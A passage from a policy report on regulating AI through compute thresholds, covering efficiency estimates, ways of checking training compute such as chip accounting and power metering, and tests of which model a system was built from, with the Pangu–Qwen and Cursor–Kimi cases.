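where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With all the models on one scale, the researchers could estimate how much less compute later ones needed to reach the same C. Their answer was about a sixfold fall per year, with a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold.

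Other estimates are just as uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a fall of between twofold and sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training (the stages after a model's main training run), is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest of the four estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute whose staff have proposed an international ban on the largest training runs. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

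| Estimate | Fall per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 40 months | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

None of these rates is very reliable. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so each estimate depends on a few models. Some methods also assume that all companies have equally good algorithms and data at any time, which is false. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could make one well-known estimate up to nine times too fast.

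*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gains came from a few changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000. That would favor compute thresholds, because developers with small budgets would benefit least from progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold, and Epoch AI thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which small developers can also use.

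New designs also keep reducing the compute needed per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese model of that name performs about as well as DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro before post-training, but uses 8 to 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, each training token takes between a sixth and a third as much compute. The saving over a whole run could be smaller, because a company can use part of it to train on more data.

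### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer answers

A developer can also improve a model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train.

The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate unpublished training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a company has a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a new 20-billion-parameter model on those tokens and nine trillion others takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the EU threshold of 10^25, although it was trained partly on the output of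 a model whose training compute was five times the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's compute figure should include the training of the larger model it descends from. If it did, the larger model's 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count again for every small model descended from it, including one that only sorts email. Leaving that training out lets a capable small model stay below the threshold.

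Reinforcement learning counts as training, but a little of it can change a model a lot. The model attempts problems such as programming tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks. A regulator who ranked the two models by compute would put them in the wrong order for those tasks. As a rough illustration, a company could once have spent $200 million on the main training run and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it would get the same performance by spending $20 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training.

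This effect may fade. Companies were expanding reinforcement learning so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI expected it to take up a large part of their training budgets within about a year. Further gains would then require more total compute again.

A training compute figure leaves out all computation done after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can let it work for longer or have it try a problem many times. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model that can't reason this way would need ten times as much training compute to do as well on three mathematics and science benchmarks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which long reasoning and repeated attempts reduce the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP.

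Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that this shift could "derail" rules based on training compute. In the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he wrote more cautiously that it could "potentially undermine" them. Much depends on where the extra computation is used. If companies use it in the laboratory to generate better training data for the next model, the EU's rules on synthetic data will count much of it. If customers use it after release, the training figure stays the same however long the model runs.

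Cost limits what customers can do, but it limits a company that answers millions of questions more than a person who wants one dangerous answer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of computation, people may need big clusters that an authority could already be monitoring.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining both kinds of compute in a weighted sum of their logarithms:

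w₁ log(training compute) + w₂ log(inference compute),

where inference means running the finished model. With equal weights, ten times as much computation per answer would make up for a tenth of the training. The measure would probably track performance better than training compute alone, but it would be hard to use as a legal trigger. The developer knows the training compute before release, whereas users help decide how long the model runs. The same model could be above the threshold for a patient user and below it for a hurried one.

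### A first filter, and which way to move it

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted. By Ansari's account, she held that the relation between compute and risk was unstable and that more compute didn't always bring more risk. Later evidence, including the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, has mostly supported her.

The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter, which selects models for closer examination but doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP burdens only a few companies, once or twice a year, and can prompt a risk assessment before training starts.

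The filter argument works better for harmless models that the threshold catches than for dangerous models that it misses, because the later examination can clear the former but nobody examines the latter. Lawmakers who want a filter should therefore set the threshold low and accept many unnecessary notifications.

Rules could also let regulators designate models below the compute threshold. The European Commission has this power, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it extends to ESM3, a protein-design model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. But the Commission has to notice such a model first, and the compute figure won't help it do so.

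Better drafting can fix some of these omissions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the revoked American executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, while the AI Act's preamble expressly includes it. The paper identifies four ways to get high capability from a model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and running a model for longer. A cumulative count can cover much of the first three if one company is responsible for the total, but it can't cover the fourth without treating use as training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) finds that this would stretch the Act's wording quite far, though the Act's updating powers help.

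Regulators disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold because they may want it to do different things. The compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models has to raise the threshold at that pace. One who wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to lower it as efficiency improves, by a factor of six a year on Ho and colleagues' estimate. If both started from 10^25 FLOP, after a year the first regulator's threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and the second's would be 1.7 × 10^24, about a thirtieth of the first.

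The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which implies that its compute threshold should rise as those models advance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The American threshold of 10^26 is becoming outdated too. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above it, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

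A higher threshold would relieve companies whose models are no longer among the most advanced by exempting those models, which may be as dangerous as before. The case for supervising them is weaker if others can soon match them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that open models running on a personal computer would make the most advanced capabilities widely available in less than a year.

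### Export controls on chips

American export controls also depend on a performance threshold, but one that is much easier to check, because anyone with a sample chip can measure its speed. A training run leaves no physical object for an official to test. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and defined the restricted chips by their performance. It issued further restrictions a year later.

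It is harder to establish what happens after a chip is sold. As Ansari observes, the controls rely on somebody being able to identify who ends up using a chip, catch diversion through third countries, and prevent a buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide no means of doing any of this. Even if officials have classified every chip correctly, a thousand permitted chips can do the work of a smaller number of prohibited ones. A threshold for training runs has a similar weakness, because a company can divide the work among several places.

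### Accounting for every chip-hour

To check a training total, an authority needs to know what the company's chips did, including any work the company didn't report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and an inspector verifies the entries. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours remaining after the verified entries are too few for a prohibited run.

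The 10,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 10^25 operations in a month. If the inspector can verify 80% of the chip-hours, the remaining 20% could still perform 2 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU threshold, but five months of unverified chip-hours would be enough to reach it. The inspector therefore needs nearly complete records over a long period and a correct list of the company's chips.

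Several kinds of evidence can fill in parts of the account. Ansari rated their readiness in April 2026.

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and technical records | How many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now with cooperative customers; needs more engineering against evasion |
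| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who controls the company renting the chips | Needs more engineering and coordination |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing large-scale computing | Usable now for rough detection; needs more engineering to identify AI |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research and development |

### Company and cloud records

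A company's own records are the least intrusive evidence. An authority can use job logs, chip invoices and saved copies of the partly trained model to recalculate a declared total and spot inconsistencies, but these records won't reveal a run that the company left out.

Employees might reveal what a compute figure leaves out. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the programmes as ready to implement. How well they work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large training run involves many engineers, which helps, but an engineer may sincerely believe that a disputed batch of data was a failed experiment.

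Cloud providers have less reason to distort the figures, since they bill by the chip-hour and the customer would notice an overcharge. They already record the type of chip, the network layout and often the power draw. Their records don't cover companies that train on their own chips, and no provider can see what a customer does elsewhere.

Providers can also estimate what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code. In research that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even with honest customers, if the software is wrong equally often about training and other jobs, it would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 jobs that are not AI training. A provider could use the software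 to decide which customers to question, but an authority could not fine anyone based on its result.

### Runs split across sites and companies

In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building constantly exchange results. Distributed training lets separate clusters work on the same model with less communication between them. At the speeds in the earlier example, each of four clusters of 5,000 chips would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in a month. Together they could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, although none would reach it alone. If each cluster belonged to a different cloud provider, all four providers could report accurately without any of them seeing a run that required notification.

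EU law applies to a training run's total compute wherever the work takes place, so the duty to notify remains even if the run is split across compute providers. But no single record would then reveal a failure to notify. Ansari mentions a proposal for these providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. For this to work on a split run, somebody would have to add up the counts across providers and recognise related companies as one customer.

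Barnett discusses several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, and having internet providers look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Each would put many more innocent users under observation, and a capable adversary might still evade detection by internet providers.

### Counting chips and reading power meters

An authority that doesn't trust the records can start by tracing the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much can be learned about them from public information. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though they had looked only for large facilities. Between hundreds of thousands and millions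 of chips had no known owner.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cluster in the earlier example is roughly that size and passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month. A site a fifth of that size might escape notice and would pass the threshold in five months. Satellite images are more useful for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the smaller site would need about four years to reach.

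Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models need less compute. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to search. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should keep working longer, partly because very few companies can make the chips.

Once an authority knows where a data centre is, it can meter the power. A high reading alone doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. But during training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Chips that answer users' questions have no shared rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated both kinds of work and wrote software that tracks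 the rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false positive rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

A regulator who acted on every five-minute result would get about three false alarms per site per day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a day's results, which reduced the false positive rate to 0.1% per run. They caught at least 87% of runs even against the most effective of the eight concealment methods they tried. In small experiments, an operator using that method needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same training result.

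These are the first good error estimates for metering a whole site, since Ansari had found no published false positive rates for power-based detection in April. However, they come from simulated data, and a real data centre may be noisier or contain other equipment with a similar cycle. The meter also detects training without measuring how many operations it takes, so an authority would again need to estimate utilisation to convert electricity use into FLOP.

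### Sending inspectors

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could now enter declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These checks would make the list of chips far more reliable, but they wouldn't show what the chips were doing, because a rack used to train a model looks the same as one used to answer questions.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The company would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspectors would start from one copy, run the same code on the same data and see whether they got the next copy. This requires a data centre that both sides trust with valuable secrets. A successful repeat confirms that the declared run took place as described, but doesn't rule out an undeclared run on other chips.

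Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data freely with each other but have only enough outside bandwidth to deliver text answers. The group could still serve users but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with small changes to existing technology, and it doesn't require access to anyone's code.

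They were thinking of agreements between rival states, where a government might devote great resources to cheating. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can question staff under threat of penalties and most companies have more to lose. But permanent cameras and rewired data centres would be a heavy burden for checking whether a model's compute is 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, especially when an honest estimate can be 30% off.

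### Hardware that counts or limits operations

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations, memory use and power. Its designers meant them for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to deceive, because software can access them.

A stronger design would put the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how such processors could combine their counts to certify that a company had trained a model with less than a given amount of compute, without disclosing the exact figure. They could also stop a training run that exceeded a limit unless the owner had a licence. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key the device uses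 to sign its statements.

Another design spreads the control across the chip in up to 10,000 small security blocks, each of which allows a set amount of computation before it needs a new licence. According to Ansari, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Unlike the enclosure, this design has no single point of failure, but it is harder to protect because an attacker can physically reach each block.

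None of these designs is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the technology, so a regulator that started now would wait until at least 2032. Older chips without the technology would remain in use. Devices attached to existing chips might come sooner, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, but in June 2026 the device was still a schematic design.

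Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That standard seems sufficient for a company subject to EU law, since a broken seal would justify a full investigation.

Even a perfect counter would not produce the figure that EU law uses. The law counts the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data, including discarded batches, but leaves out failed experiments. The chip performs the same multiplications and additions for both, so the authority would have to go back to the company's records to tell them apart.

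## Claims about which model a system was built from

Some rules depend on which company or country a model comes from, and two models with the same training compute can differ in both. Governments ban or limit models from particular developers. Under the EU's one-third test, a company can become the provider of a model it has heavily modified. Some developers set conditions for anything others build from their models. To apply any of these rules, somebody has to establish where the model came from.

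Identifying the model a system was built from is difficult with open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An engineer can find a radio on a mast and take it down, but a model is harder to trace because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside a product without disclosing where it came from. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

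### What American rules count as a covered model

The narrowest definition is already law, in Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The section requires the Defense Department to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and forbids contractors to use it on defence contracts. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, defines this as "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also covers AI from DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High Flyer, and from companies that High Flyer funds, supports or partly owns.

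The definition doesn't mention fine-tuned, renamed or distilled models. A DeepSeek model with a new name is still one that DeepSeek developed, so the ban applies, although the breach is harder to find. It is less clear whether the ban covers a DeepSeek model that an American company fine-tunes on its own data. A lawyer could argue that DeepSeek developed the result, because it did most of the work, or that the American company did, because the finished model is its product. The word "successor" doesn't help much, since on the most natural reading a successor must also come from DeepSeek. A model that an American company trained from scratch on DeepSeek's answers is probably outside the definition.

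Section 1532 has a second, broader category that includes any AI company based in China or on certain US government lists. For these companies, the Secretary of Defense only has to consider issuing guidance, and the ban applies to contractors only if the Secretary issues it. The Secretary can also waive either ban for purposes such as research, security testing and critical missions. Freshfields advises that contractors need to investigate an AI product's origins and ownership to know whether the definitions cover it.

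Later proposals go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 and a separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It softened the clause in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

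| Text | Status | Models it targets | Products built from those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | In force | DeepSeek, High Flyer and its affiliates | Not mentioned |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Proposed | Ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu | Covered if substantially derived through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation (storing the parameters with fewer digits) |
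| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced 1 October 2026 | Models from "foreign entities of concern" | Software that relies on them is covered |
| GSA clause, March 2026 | Replaced in June | Any AI component that a non-US entity makes, develops or controls | Covered, including open-source components |
| GSA clause, June 2026 | Proposed | Language models outside US jurisdiction and control | Incidental foreign components allowed if they bring no risk of foreign control |

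The U.S. Senate's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), came out of committee on 15 June. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version but the Senate had not.

Section 1651 would close the gap for fine-tuned and distilled models, but its trigger is much harder to check. A start-up might train a model on a public collection of questions and answers without knowing that Alibaba's Qwen generated a tenth of the answers. Even if it knew, it would have to decide whether a tenth makes its model "substantially" derived from Qwen, and no laboratory test can settle what that word means.

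Contractors made a related complaint about GSA's March draft, which would have required them to trace every component. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, proposed exempting AI embedded in ordinary commercial tools and AI that only supports the work, so that the clause would apply only where AI directly produces what the government is paying for. This would greatly reduce the number of models whose origin anyone has to establish. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, relies on a list of foreign entities. To get off the list, an owner would have to certify, with supporting information, that no foreign adversary produced or developed the AI, and a federal council would have to agree.

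State governments began restricting DeepSeek in early 2025, when its app briefly became the most downloaded in the United States, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). An official can look for the app on a government phone but can't see whether a supplier's chatbot runs on DeepSeek's weights.

Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the administration has also discussed making companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Disclosure is less strict than a ban, but it depends on the same classification. A company using a heavily modified version of Qwen would have to decide whether its model was still Chinese.

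Private licences can also depend on which model a system was built from. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2.5 model, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, covers the model and "any derivative works". A company that uses either in a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the Kimi name. Some newer Chinese licences instead require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

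### Comparing weights

Researchers call the features that identify a model its fingerprint. *AdaptPrint* (2026) explains that a developer usually adds a watermark on purpose, whereas a fingerprint comes from the model's own parameters or behaviour. A tester can therefore look for a fingerprint without the developer's help. White-box tests use the model's internals, and black-box tests use only its answers.

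If the tester has both sets of weights and the two models have the same structure, the simplest test is to compare the weights position by position. Developers start training from random numbers, so the weights at any given position in two separately trained models are almost unrelated, while a fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's.

The owner of a copy can defeat a parameter-by-parameter comparison by shuffling the units inside a layer. The units have no natural order, so the model still gives the same answers if the owner adjusts the neighbouring parameters to match. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) instead uses spectral fingerprints. The spectrum of a block of parameters describes how strongly the block stretches its input in different directions, and shuffling doesn't change it. The paper also shows that earlier methods can fail to tell models apart in many cases of shared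 ancestry.

A merged model combines the parameters of several others, so it has more than one parent. *modelDNA* (2026) takes fingerprints from a sample of such a model's weights and tries to identify its parents. An authority enforcing a ban on derived models would need a method like this, because a model that is one-tenth Qwen may resemble Qwen only weakly.

Other white-box tests examine what happens inside a model as it runs. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns associated with refusing a request. These stayed highly similar after quantisation, fine-tuning and merging, but not after attacks that break a model's safety training. This weakness matters because people often remove the refusals from open models, and someone who did so to get a more compliant model would erase the fingerprint by accident. The House committees put the cost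 of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars.

A method that works on language models may also fail on other kinds of models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested white-box methods designed for text on models that also handle other media, such as images, and found the methods much worse at identifying these models.

### Comparing answers

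A government buyer seldom gets a supplier's weights, particularly if the supplier has something to hide. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić et al., 2025) presents a test that needs only the models' outputs. It relies on fine-tuning usually changing a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model and its parent should still respond alike to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning.

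The tester gives the suspect model and its alleged parent a varied set of random prompts and counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models also match sometimes, because almost any model will continue "The capital of France is" the same way. The tester therefore repeats the comparison with control models that are not the suspect's parents, then checks whether the suspect matches its alleged parent more often than it matches any of them.

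Suppose an agency thinks that a supplier's chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of a banned model. It gives both models 1,000 prompts, and they choose the same next word on 560. Of ten control models, the one closest to the chatbot matches it on 500. If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(2 × 0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

where 0.53 is the average of the two rates, and the calculation treats the two counts as independent. The observed difference of 0.06 is 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 0.4% of the time, so an agency that had set its limit at 1% would conclude that the models were related.

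The same result is much weaker evidence if the agency had no particular parent in mind and tried 20 banned models in turn. Even if the chatbot came from none of them, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one would produce such a large difference. The simplest correction is to divide the 1% limit by 20, and the result does not meet the new limit of 0.05%. With 2,000 prompts and the same rates, the difference would be 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce that less than 0.01% of the time, which meets the stricter limit. Prompts cost little to run, so a tester can usually rule out luck by using more of them.

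Using more prompts doesn't help if the controls are badly chosen. Suppose the chatbot and the banned model were both trained mainly on Chinese text, and all ten controls mainly on English. The chatbot may match the banned model more often because of the language, and with enough prompts the result will look like overwhelming evidence that one was built from the other. Good controls are models that the chatbot was not built from but that otherwise resemble the banned model. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to be sure that a control fits this description.

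The test also can't show which model came first. If a Chinese developer and an American one each fine-tuned the same American model, their products would resemble each other even though neither was built from the other. Release dates and the common ancestor might explain the resemblance, if the tester thought to look for a common ancestor.

If an agency tested everything it bought and few products contained a banned model, a large share of its accusations could be false even with an accurate test. The results might be good enough for deciding which suppliers to question, but not for cancelling contracts.

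### Newer tests, and suppliers who try to evade them

To construct a fingerprint, *Stemma* (2026) needs the source model's logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token, but it needs only text from the suspect. The test suits bans on open-weight models, because an agency can run DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models itself. It is less suited to accusations that a system was built from a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because outsiders can't run those models themselves, so normally only the company making the accusation could carry out the test.

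*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to each prompt and records how each model's answers shift. It measures each shift against that model's average shift, then compares how the two models respond to the same change. Two good models may give similar answers because both are right, but they have less reason to react the same way to an odd rewording. On LeaFBench, a standard set of tests, the method consistently beat other black-box methods that need no training. This ranking does not show how often the method would wrongly accuse a supplier.

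*Stemma* assumes that the supplier may know how the test works but doesn't know the specific questions and hasn't adapted the product to evade them. This is reasonable for ordinary suppliers, who may not know what is inside a component they bought. A supplier that knew it was breaking a ban could filter out strange questions, reword every answer or send suspicious users to a different model. Test results from models without these defenses would then overstate how many violations an agency could catch.

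### Traces of distillation

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. A model trained from scratch on Claude's answers shares no weights with Claude, so comparing their weights would normally show no relation. Their answers may be similar, but that could also be because both developers train on much of the same public text.

A watermark could provide better evidence if it survived training. A model trained on a lot of watermarked text may learn some of the slight preferences for particular words that the watermark introduced. With a watermark such as SynthID-Text, these preferences depend on the preceding tokens, so the model could learn them only for word sequences that recur in its training data. The signal would be faint, but the tester can generate as much text from the suspect model as necessary. Suppose its output has an average watermark score of 0.501, compared with 0.500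 for unmarked text. With 30 independent scores per token, about 180,000 tokens would be enough to detect the difference 99% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%.

Finding such a trace would show that the model had learned from watermarked text, but not how its developer got the text. People post chatbot answers on the web, and a developer that collected public pages would pick up some of them innocently. To distinguish this from a deliberate campaign, the tester would have to know how strong a trace ordinary web data leaves. Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026, too late to help with the accusations it had made in February and June.

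### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, accusing Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Zhang (2025), in the business outlet TMTPost, reports two pieces of evidence. The two models' attention parameters, which control how a model relates the words of a text to each other, had distributions with a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei's published code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

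Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), and that it was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards.

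Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The copyright notice shows that Huawei's engineers used some of Alibaba's code, which Huawei more or less conceded. But code describes how to run a model, and a company can use another's code with parameters it trained itself. The correlation is more relevant because it concerns the parameters, but a high correlation means little without correlations between unrelated models for comparison. For example, if attention parameters in most language models become more widely spread from the first layer to the last, almost any two models will correlate strongly.

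Huawei's reply was also weak because the company offered only its word. Building the model on Ascend chips doesn't rule out starting from Qwen's weights, since a developer can load weights onto any suitable hardware. Logs and saved copies from early in training would have been much better evidence, because they would show the model developing from random weights.

The analysis was later deleted from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The deletion doesn't show that the analysis was wrong, and the public exchange didn't settle whether it was. Both models' weights were public, so this was about as easy as a provenance test gets.

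### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. The company didn't mention in its announcement that the model was built from Kimi K2.5. Users reportedly noticed a model name referring to Kimi in an address the software used. One of them asked on Cursor's forum why the company had left this out when Kimi's licence required large commercial users to display the name.

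Cursor then confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, said that Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the compute and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use as part of an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2. The company took Kimi's open weights, continued training on a lot of code and then applied reinforcement learning, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains.

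Cursor settled this dispute without a fingerprint test by admitting which model it had used, after a leftover name led users to ask. If Cursor had changed the name, users might never have asked. A test that assumes fine-tuning changes a model only slightly might also have been unreliable, since Cursor appears to have used about three times as much compute as went into the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Robinson's figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would imply a different ratio if reinforcement learning took much of the compute.

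Even if everyone agrees on the facts, the model's legal status depends on which rule is applied. If three quarters of the compute was Cursor's, its modification was nine times the limit in the EU's indicative test, and the company would clearly count as the provider. The flat ban in section 1532 wouldn't apply, because Moonshot is neither DeepSeek nor, as far as is known, a High Flyer company. Section 1651 does name Moonshot, so a defence contractor that wanted to use Composer 2 would have to decide whether it is substantially derived from Kimi. Cursor started from Kimi's weights, but three quarters of the total compute was spent by Cursor, an American company.

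The licence question was easier to resolve because Moonshot owned the rights and could say it was satisfied, whereas a developer can't waive a government ban.

### American accusations of distillation

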